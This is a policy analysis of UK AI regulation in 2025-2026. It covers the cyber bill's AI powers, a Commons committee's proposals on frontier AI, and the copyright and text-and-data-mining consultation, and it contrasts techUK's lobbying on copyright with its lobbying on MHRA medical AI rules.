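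Ministers resisted a general AI law. In a letter of 23 September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese.

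On 19 October the government nevertheless tabled an amendment to the cyber bill seeking new powers. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, these would help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described much broader powers. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or order it to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objected that ministers had introduced the powers at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine them. The two accounts are compatible because much will depend on secondary legislation,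 on which the government has promised to consult industry. The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

techUK had commented on the bill in detail eight months before ministers tabled the AI clause. In techUK's *Briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), it welcomed the bill's purpose and set conditions. It wanted public criteria for choosing critical suppliers, who should matter to a whole system and not just to one customer. It objected that up to 14 regulators might oversee the same service. It asked for safeguards on ministers' power to give companies orders, since "reliance on national security is insufficient" when governments largely define the term themselves.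 It also proposed a higher threshold for reporting incidents, which most members supported and some wanted to tighten further.

Elsewhere, techUK asked for more law. It suggested making company boards accountable for cyber resilience, and many of its members wanted the bill to cover the public sector. The briefing shows how techUK approaches a binding law once there is a text to amend, but it predates the AI clause and so does not assess it.

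On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most extensive proposals for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps in the UK's framework and made recommendations on each:

1. The government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
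4. Controls on training, containment and developers' internal use of models are too weak.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

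The power to halt deployment resembles Clement-Jones's emergency switch, but the committee made it part of a larger system in which officials would already have access to the model and evidence about its safety. The committee also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*, reports that he also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models".

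techUK does not appear to have commented publicly on Clement-Jones's amendment, the AI clause, either committee's report or Reynolds's statement, so its position on them is not on record. Walker was due to open the Digital Ethics Summit on 2 December, four days before the interview. In the programme, techUK listed for discussion "the geopolitical moves to control access to the most powerful AI models" and called trust "the defining currency of adoption". Those were topics for panels, and the programme took no side on legislation.

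### Would a law cost Britain access?

Reynolds argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese companies for most of the best models but is a small part of their market. If a British law added months of testing, a developer might release its model elsewhere first or not release it in Britain at all. British companies would then compete without tools that their rivals had. Smith adds that this would also weaken security, because the same models find software flaws that defenders need to fix before attackers exploit them.

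Some evidence supports this. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU, which has a comprehensive AI Act, was four percentage points higher, and the Act may not explain all of that difference. But the EU is also a much larger market, so a developer might accept rules there that it would not accept for Britain alone. The figures suggest that regulation can delay some models, but they give little support to the idea that Britain would lose access to frontier models in general.

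Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, Constantin reports. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already said that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or act when AISI judges a model more dangerous than the company does. This is a serious weakness because developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse. A statutory power would prevent any company that wanted to stay in the British market from refusing.

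Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true, but the ultimate penalty for a foreign company that refuses those terms is to keep its product out, which is what Reynolds wants to avoid. The threat works only if the developer would rather follow the rules than lose its British customers. It is least effective against open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are beyond the UK's jurisdiction, which is one reason it also wanted an international convention.

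The risk to access also varies by proposal. A duty to prove a model safe before release could delay it, but a duty to report incidents applies after something has gone wrong, and whistleblower protection need not delay anything. Reynolds's objection is a reason to be careful about requiring proof of safety before release, but a much weaker reason to do without the other two measures.

The committee also argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in additional annual output. techUK has linked governance to trust too, and Holden did so again after Bletchley Park. But the OECD did not estimate how much of AI's contribution depends on a law. New liability rules have a more obvious use for a business that fears having to pay for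 a developer's error than for one that distrusts AI because it makes mistakes and may want a better product.

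## techUK on copyright and medical AI: the position applied to specific rules

techUK has said little about what a law on frontier AI should contain. It has been far more specific about copyright and medical AI, where the government and a regulator consulted on particular rules.

### Why AI training raises copyright

Developers have to copy billions of texts, images or recordings to train a generative model, and under UK law the copyright owner controls copying. But copyright protects the way a work expresses something, not the facts in it, so developers argue that a model that only learns patterns takes nothing that belongs to the author. Rights holders reply that the developer still copied the works, whatever the model learned from them.

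A text and data mining exception would settle the argument by allowing people to copy works for computer analysis without a licence. The UK already has a narrow one in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that it covers only non-commercial purposes and works to which the user has lawful access. A university can rely on it for research, but a company training a model to sell cannot.

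In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options, which it lists in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright by requiring a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: introduce a broad exception for data mining.
- Option 3: introduce an exception from which rights holders could opt out, and make developers more open about their training data.

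Ministers preferred option 3, under which authors and publishers could still refuse AI training, but only in a form that a developer's software could read. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit. It is a crude tool because a photographer who wants search engines to find her pictures cannot easily use it to refuse only AI training.

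### techUK's position and the Data (Use and Access) Bill

techUK set out its view as the consultation closed. Walker and Verseckaite (2025), in *AI, creativity, and copyright*, wrote that option 2 would give the UK's AI sector the strongest competitive advantage. They called option 3 a "big compromise" for the industry, but one it could accept if developers could detect opt-outs automatically and the law defined what counted as reasonable efforts to respect them. It was also "the very minimum needed to remain competitive". They opposed applying UK copyright duties to models trained abroad. To show what was at stake, they cited estimates by the policy group UK Day One that a licensing-only regime would cost the economy at least £29.9 billion over five years, while a broad exception would add about £22 billion.

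Before ministers had analysed the responses, the House of Lords passed amendments on AI, transparency and copyright to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was nearing the end of its passage. techUK said in a statement that the bill was "not a copyright bill" and was "fundamentally the wrong vehicle" for such a contested subject.

Antony Walker wrote to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, on 19 May 2025 that techUK supported the Bill and encouraged the government to keep resisting the amendments. He objected that the amendments would bypass the consultation and put a single sector's interests first. Four days later, techUK (2025) summarised the letter as restating that the Bill was "the wrong legislative vehicle", though the letter does not contain the words "wrong vehicle".

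This was a fair point about procedure, since ministers had received thousands of responses and had not yet answered them. It was also convenient for techUK, because ministers had already said they preferred an option it could accept, and developers had no new duty to disclose anything while ministers deliberated. In February techUK had described that option, option 3, as the least the industry could accept, but by May it said the option struck "the fairest balance" between the two sectors.

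The Bill went back and forth between the Commons and the Lords until they reached a compromise, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). The government agreed to publish an economic impact assessment of the four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, both by 18 March 2026. The Act imposed no transparency duty on developers, as techUK had asked, although ministers had already been resisting the amendments before Walker wrote.

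### The argument that training will move abroad

Walker explained techUK's reasoning to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 9 December 2025. When the chair, Baroness Keeley, told him that the government had moved on from option 3, he said techUK still considered it a relevant way forward.

Walker's argument rests on the fact that copyright is national. A developer that trains a model in the United States does so under American law, where companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. It can then sell the finished model in Britain. A stricter British rule would therefore not stop anyone copying British works in America, but it would give developers a reason to keep their engineers and computers there. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, who appeared beside Walker, gave the example of Stability AI, a British company sued by Getty Images. She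 said Getty's case failed partly because Stability had done its training in the US. In November 2026, Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal to overturn its defeat, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Walker thought option 3 would create a market because the exception would bring training to Britain, the opt-outs would show developers which works they had to pay for, and the two sides would negotiate. The exception would also open up material that nobody would bother to license, such as blurred photographs that help self-driving cars recognise their surroundings. He stressed that this mattered for small models and for refining existing ones, where energy costs are less of an obstacle. Ali added that university researchers may mine data for their research but lose that freedom when they start a company.

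Walker was more guarded about transparency, which he said divided techUK's members more than any other subject. He called it part of the solution but not "the holy grail". He said a detailed list of training data might reveal trade secrets, and that if a company had to publish one in Britain but not in America, its lawyers would advise it to train in America. Viscount Colville said creators needed to know the individual web addresses a developer had used. Walker replied that large publishers and developers had struck major deals in the US without such a requirement. He cited a count of 36 significant deals in a year, most of them American.

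Those deals show that a large publisher can manage without a disclosure law, because it has lawyers, a valuable archive and the option of suing. But a novelist who cannot find out whether a developer copied her book has much less to bargain with. Walker acknowledged the problem and suggested collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates for many creators. That organisation would still have to divide the money, and it could hardly do so fairly without knowing whose work the developer had used.

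Peers had other objections. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the third witness, had compared AI training to a person learning from what they read. Lord Knight pointed out that somebody has usually paid for the book, newspaper or television programme. He also thought developers would need better data as their products matured, and would license it whether or not Britain had an exception. Colville, who works in television, said broadcasters also found it difficult to trace copyright owners but had to do it anyway.

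The committee's report, published on 6 March 2026, found that the threat to creators came from widespread unlicensed use and limited transparency, not from outdated UK copyright law (the SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026)). It asked the government to reject a broad commercial exception, make transparency a statutory obligation and help a licensing market develop, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). The peers called weakening copyright for the sake of AI a "poor bet", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* (2026). Rights holders had argued much the same. The British Copyright Council denied that the law was ambiguous and wanted detailed, enforceable disclosure rules.

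Five days later techUK (2026) rejected the committee's main recommendations, though it agreed that the licensing market should be left to develop. It wrote that Britain had to choose between being "an AI maker or an AI taker". It also said that training models overseas would reduce demand for British data centres, and that the committee could not easily have the sovereign AI models it wanted while restricting the data used to train them. Walker complained that the committee had not wanted to hear about other countries. The chair did cut the witnesses off several times when they turned to American law, but Knight asked about Japan and Colville asked about the EU.

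techUK is right that a British copyright rule cannot control what a developer copies in California. It is less clear that option 3 would bring the developer to Britain. If companies train wherever the law is most permissive, they will still prefer a country with no opt-outs. Some in the AI sector told the government exactly this, and it is really an argument for option 2. Ministers could also try to reach foreign developers by making disclosure a condition of selling a model in Britain, which techUK opposes. That might lead some developers to withhold their products, the same risk that ministers fear from a law on frontier AI.

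Estimates of the investment at stake are weak. Sinclair told the peers that an exception would be worth £1 billion to £2 billion a year, but the figure came from a study CCIA had commissioned. The government concluded in its March report that it had only "limited and uncertain evidence" of how copyright affects AI in the UK.

*Copyright and AI* (2025), from the copyright research centre CREATe, offered a compromise between the two camps. It argued that an opt-out would be hard to implement and would itself raise costs for new companies. It proposed keeping the need for permission but extending the research exception to all research, commercial or not, until a product reaches the market. Licensing and transparency duties would begin then. This would help the university spin-outs Ali was worried about without letting developers sell models trained on unlicensed work.

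### Where copyright policy stands

On 18 March 2026 Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, told Parliament in *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026) that the government "no longer has a preferred option". Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reported that only 3% of respondents had backed option 3. Most responses came from the creative industries and many followed a template, so the figure is a poor guide to public opinion, but it shows how little support ministers had found for their compromise. CCIA (2026) thought the new plans pointed towards a heavier regulatory burden.

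Kendall promised work on digital replicas of people's faces and voices, labels for AI-generated content, creators' control over their work (including transparency), and help for independent creators. Progress has been slow. Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked in a letter of 13 October (*AI and copyright*, 2026) when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

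A statutory transparency duty is still possible. In August, the government replied to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, saying it would consider one as part of its review of creators' control, but would not change copyright law unless the changes were workable and supported both sectors. For now, the law is the same as it was in 2024, so techUK has avoided the disclosure duty it opposed but has not obtained the exception it wanted.

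### What techUK asked of the medicines regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, such as a program sold to find strokes on brain scans. Existing rules suit devices that stay the same once they are on sale, but an AI system may change with every update. It may also become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients, a problem known as drift.

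In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to recommend a new framework, and in December it issued a call for evidence. techUK consulted its members in forums and at a roundtable with MHRA officials. techUK (2026) published a summary of its response in February.

techUK's main proposal was a "dual-path" system, with a fast track for low-risk products and a full assessment for the rest. It also wanted quicker approval for low-risk updates that did not alter a product's intended use. Its second concern was that a company that has satisfied the MHRA may still have to pass separate checks at one NHS trust after another. It asked for reusable assurance, so that many buyers could accept the same assessment, and for a single point of entry to the various regulatory schemes.

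Other requests would give manufacturers more explicit obligations. techUK asked the MHRA to define how companies should monitor a product after sale, including how to watch for drift and improper use and when to escalate a problem. It also asked for clearer guidance on liability. Its members warned that restrictive reforms might not work unless the MHRA had the capacity to handle a coming influx of AI products and give companies practical support. techUK had made a similar complaint about regulators' resources in 2023.

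techUK described all this as "significant reform", and it is more than a request for fewer rules. Some of it would still lighten the load. techUK believes the MHRA's framework classifies too many low-risk tools as medical devices, and that slow approval drives clinicians towards "shadow AI", general-purpose tools that nobody has assessed for medical use. That is plausible, but the summary offers no figures for it. The MHRA could also tackle shadow AI from the other direction, by supervising the general-purpose tools.

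### Liability and the review's results

If a hospital's AI system misses a stroke and the radiologist trusts it, the patient could blame the manufacturer for a faulty product, the hospital for failing to check it, or the radiologist for relying on it. In its summary, techUK warned that unclear liability creates "a pervasive fear environment" and makes each hospital repeat checks to protect itself, but it did not say who should pay.

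The 761 people and organisations that answered the call for evidence did not agree on liability either. According to the MHRA's summary of their responses, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), some put liability on the clinician, some on the healthcare provider and some on the manufacturer. Many favoured dividing it according to each party's role. One industry organisation suggested that responsibility should follow control, which would often make the manufacturer responsible for the design and the hospital responsible for how staff used the AI.

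In June, techUK (2026) claimed that six of the ten key findings matched its own positions. The overlap is real, but the findings describe what respondents, including techUK, told the Commission. techUK also presented a warning about "excessive fear among clinicians" as the Commission echoing its argument, but the warning came from a charity. techUK left out that the charity went on to say the manufacturer should bear most of the liability when a defect in its product causes harm.

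It also left out the sharpest disagreement, which was over how strict the current rules are. Among patient and public respondents, 77% thought the rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents found them restrictive to some degree. Yet most industry respondents also considered the rules insufficient on safety standards and on monitoring after sale.

The Commission made its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it proposed:

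- staged authorisation, compared to a learner driver's L-plates, under which a new model would start work under close supervision and gain fuller approval as it proved itself
- continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working life
- a public means of searching for safety information, including adverse incidents
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

techUK's list also included monitoring. Under staged authorisation, a product would advance on evidence from real use, whereas techUK's similar fast track would sort products by risk at the start. The recommendations in techUK's summary did not include the search facility or the enforcement powers. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which provided research for the Commission, thought the real test would be whether the NHS had the skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale required. The government has promised a response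 but, when the report appeared, had not committed to any of its recommendations.

### Why techUK asks for duties in one case and resists them in the other

techUK has not explained the contrast itself, so any account of its motives is an inference. The most likely one is that the two sets of duties do different things for its members. A developer that publishes its training data takes on costs and legal risk, and most of the benefit goes to rights holders. A manufacturer that meets a clear medical standard gets something in return, because hospitals will buy a product they trust and the company knows what a court is likely to expect of it. Clear standards also help it against competitors that sell unassessed tools.

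A developer can train a model in America and sell it in Britain, so techUK can credibly warn that strict copyright rules will drive training abroad. But a company that wants to sell a diagnostic system to the NHS has to satisfy the MHRA wherever it built the system. Moving its engineers abroad would not exempt it from a bad rule, so it has a strong reason to ask for a better one.

techUK would probably say that it wants the same thing in both cases, namely rules that companies can understand and plan around. There is some truth in this, since it presents the copyright exception as a source of legal certainty. But option 1 would have provided certainty too, because every developer would have known that it needed a licence, and techUK opposed it. The equivalent test in medicine would be a clear rule that made manufacturers liable for most of the harm their products cause.
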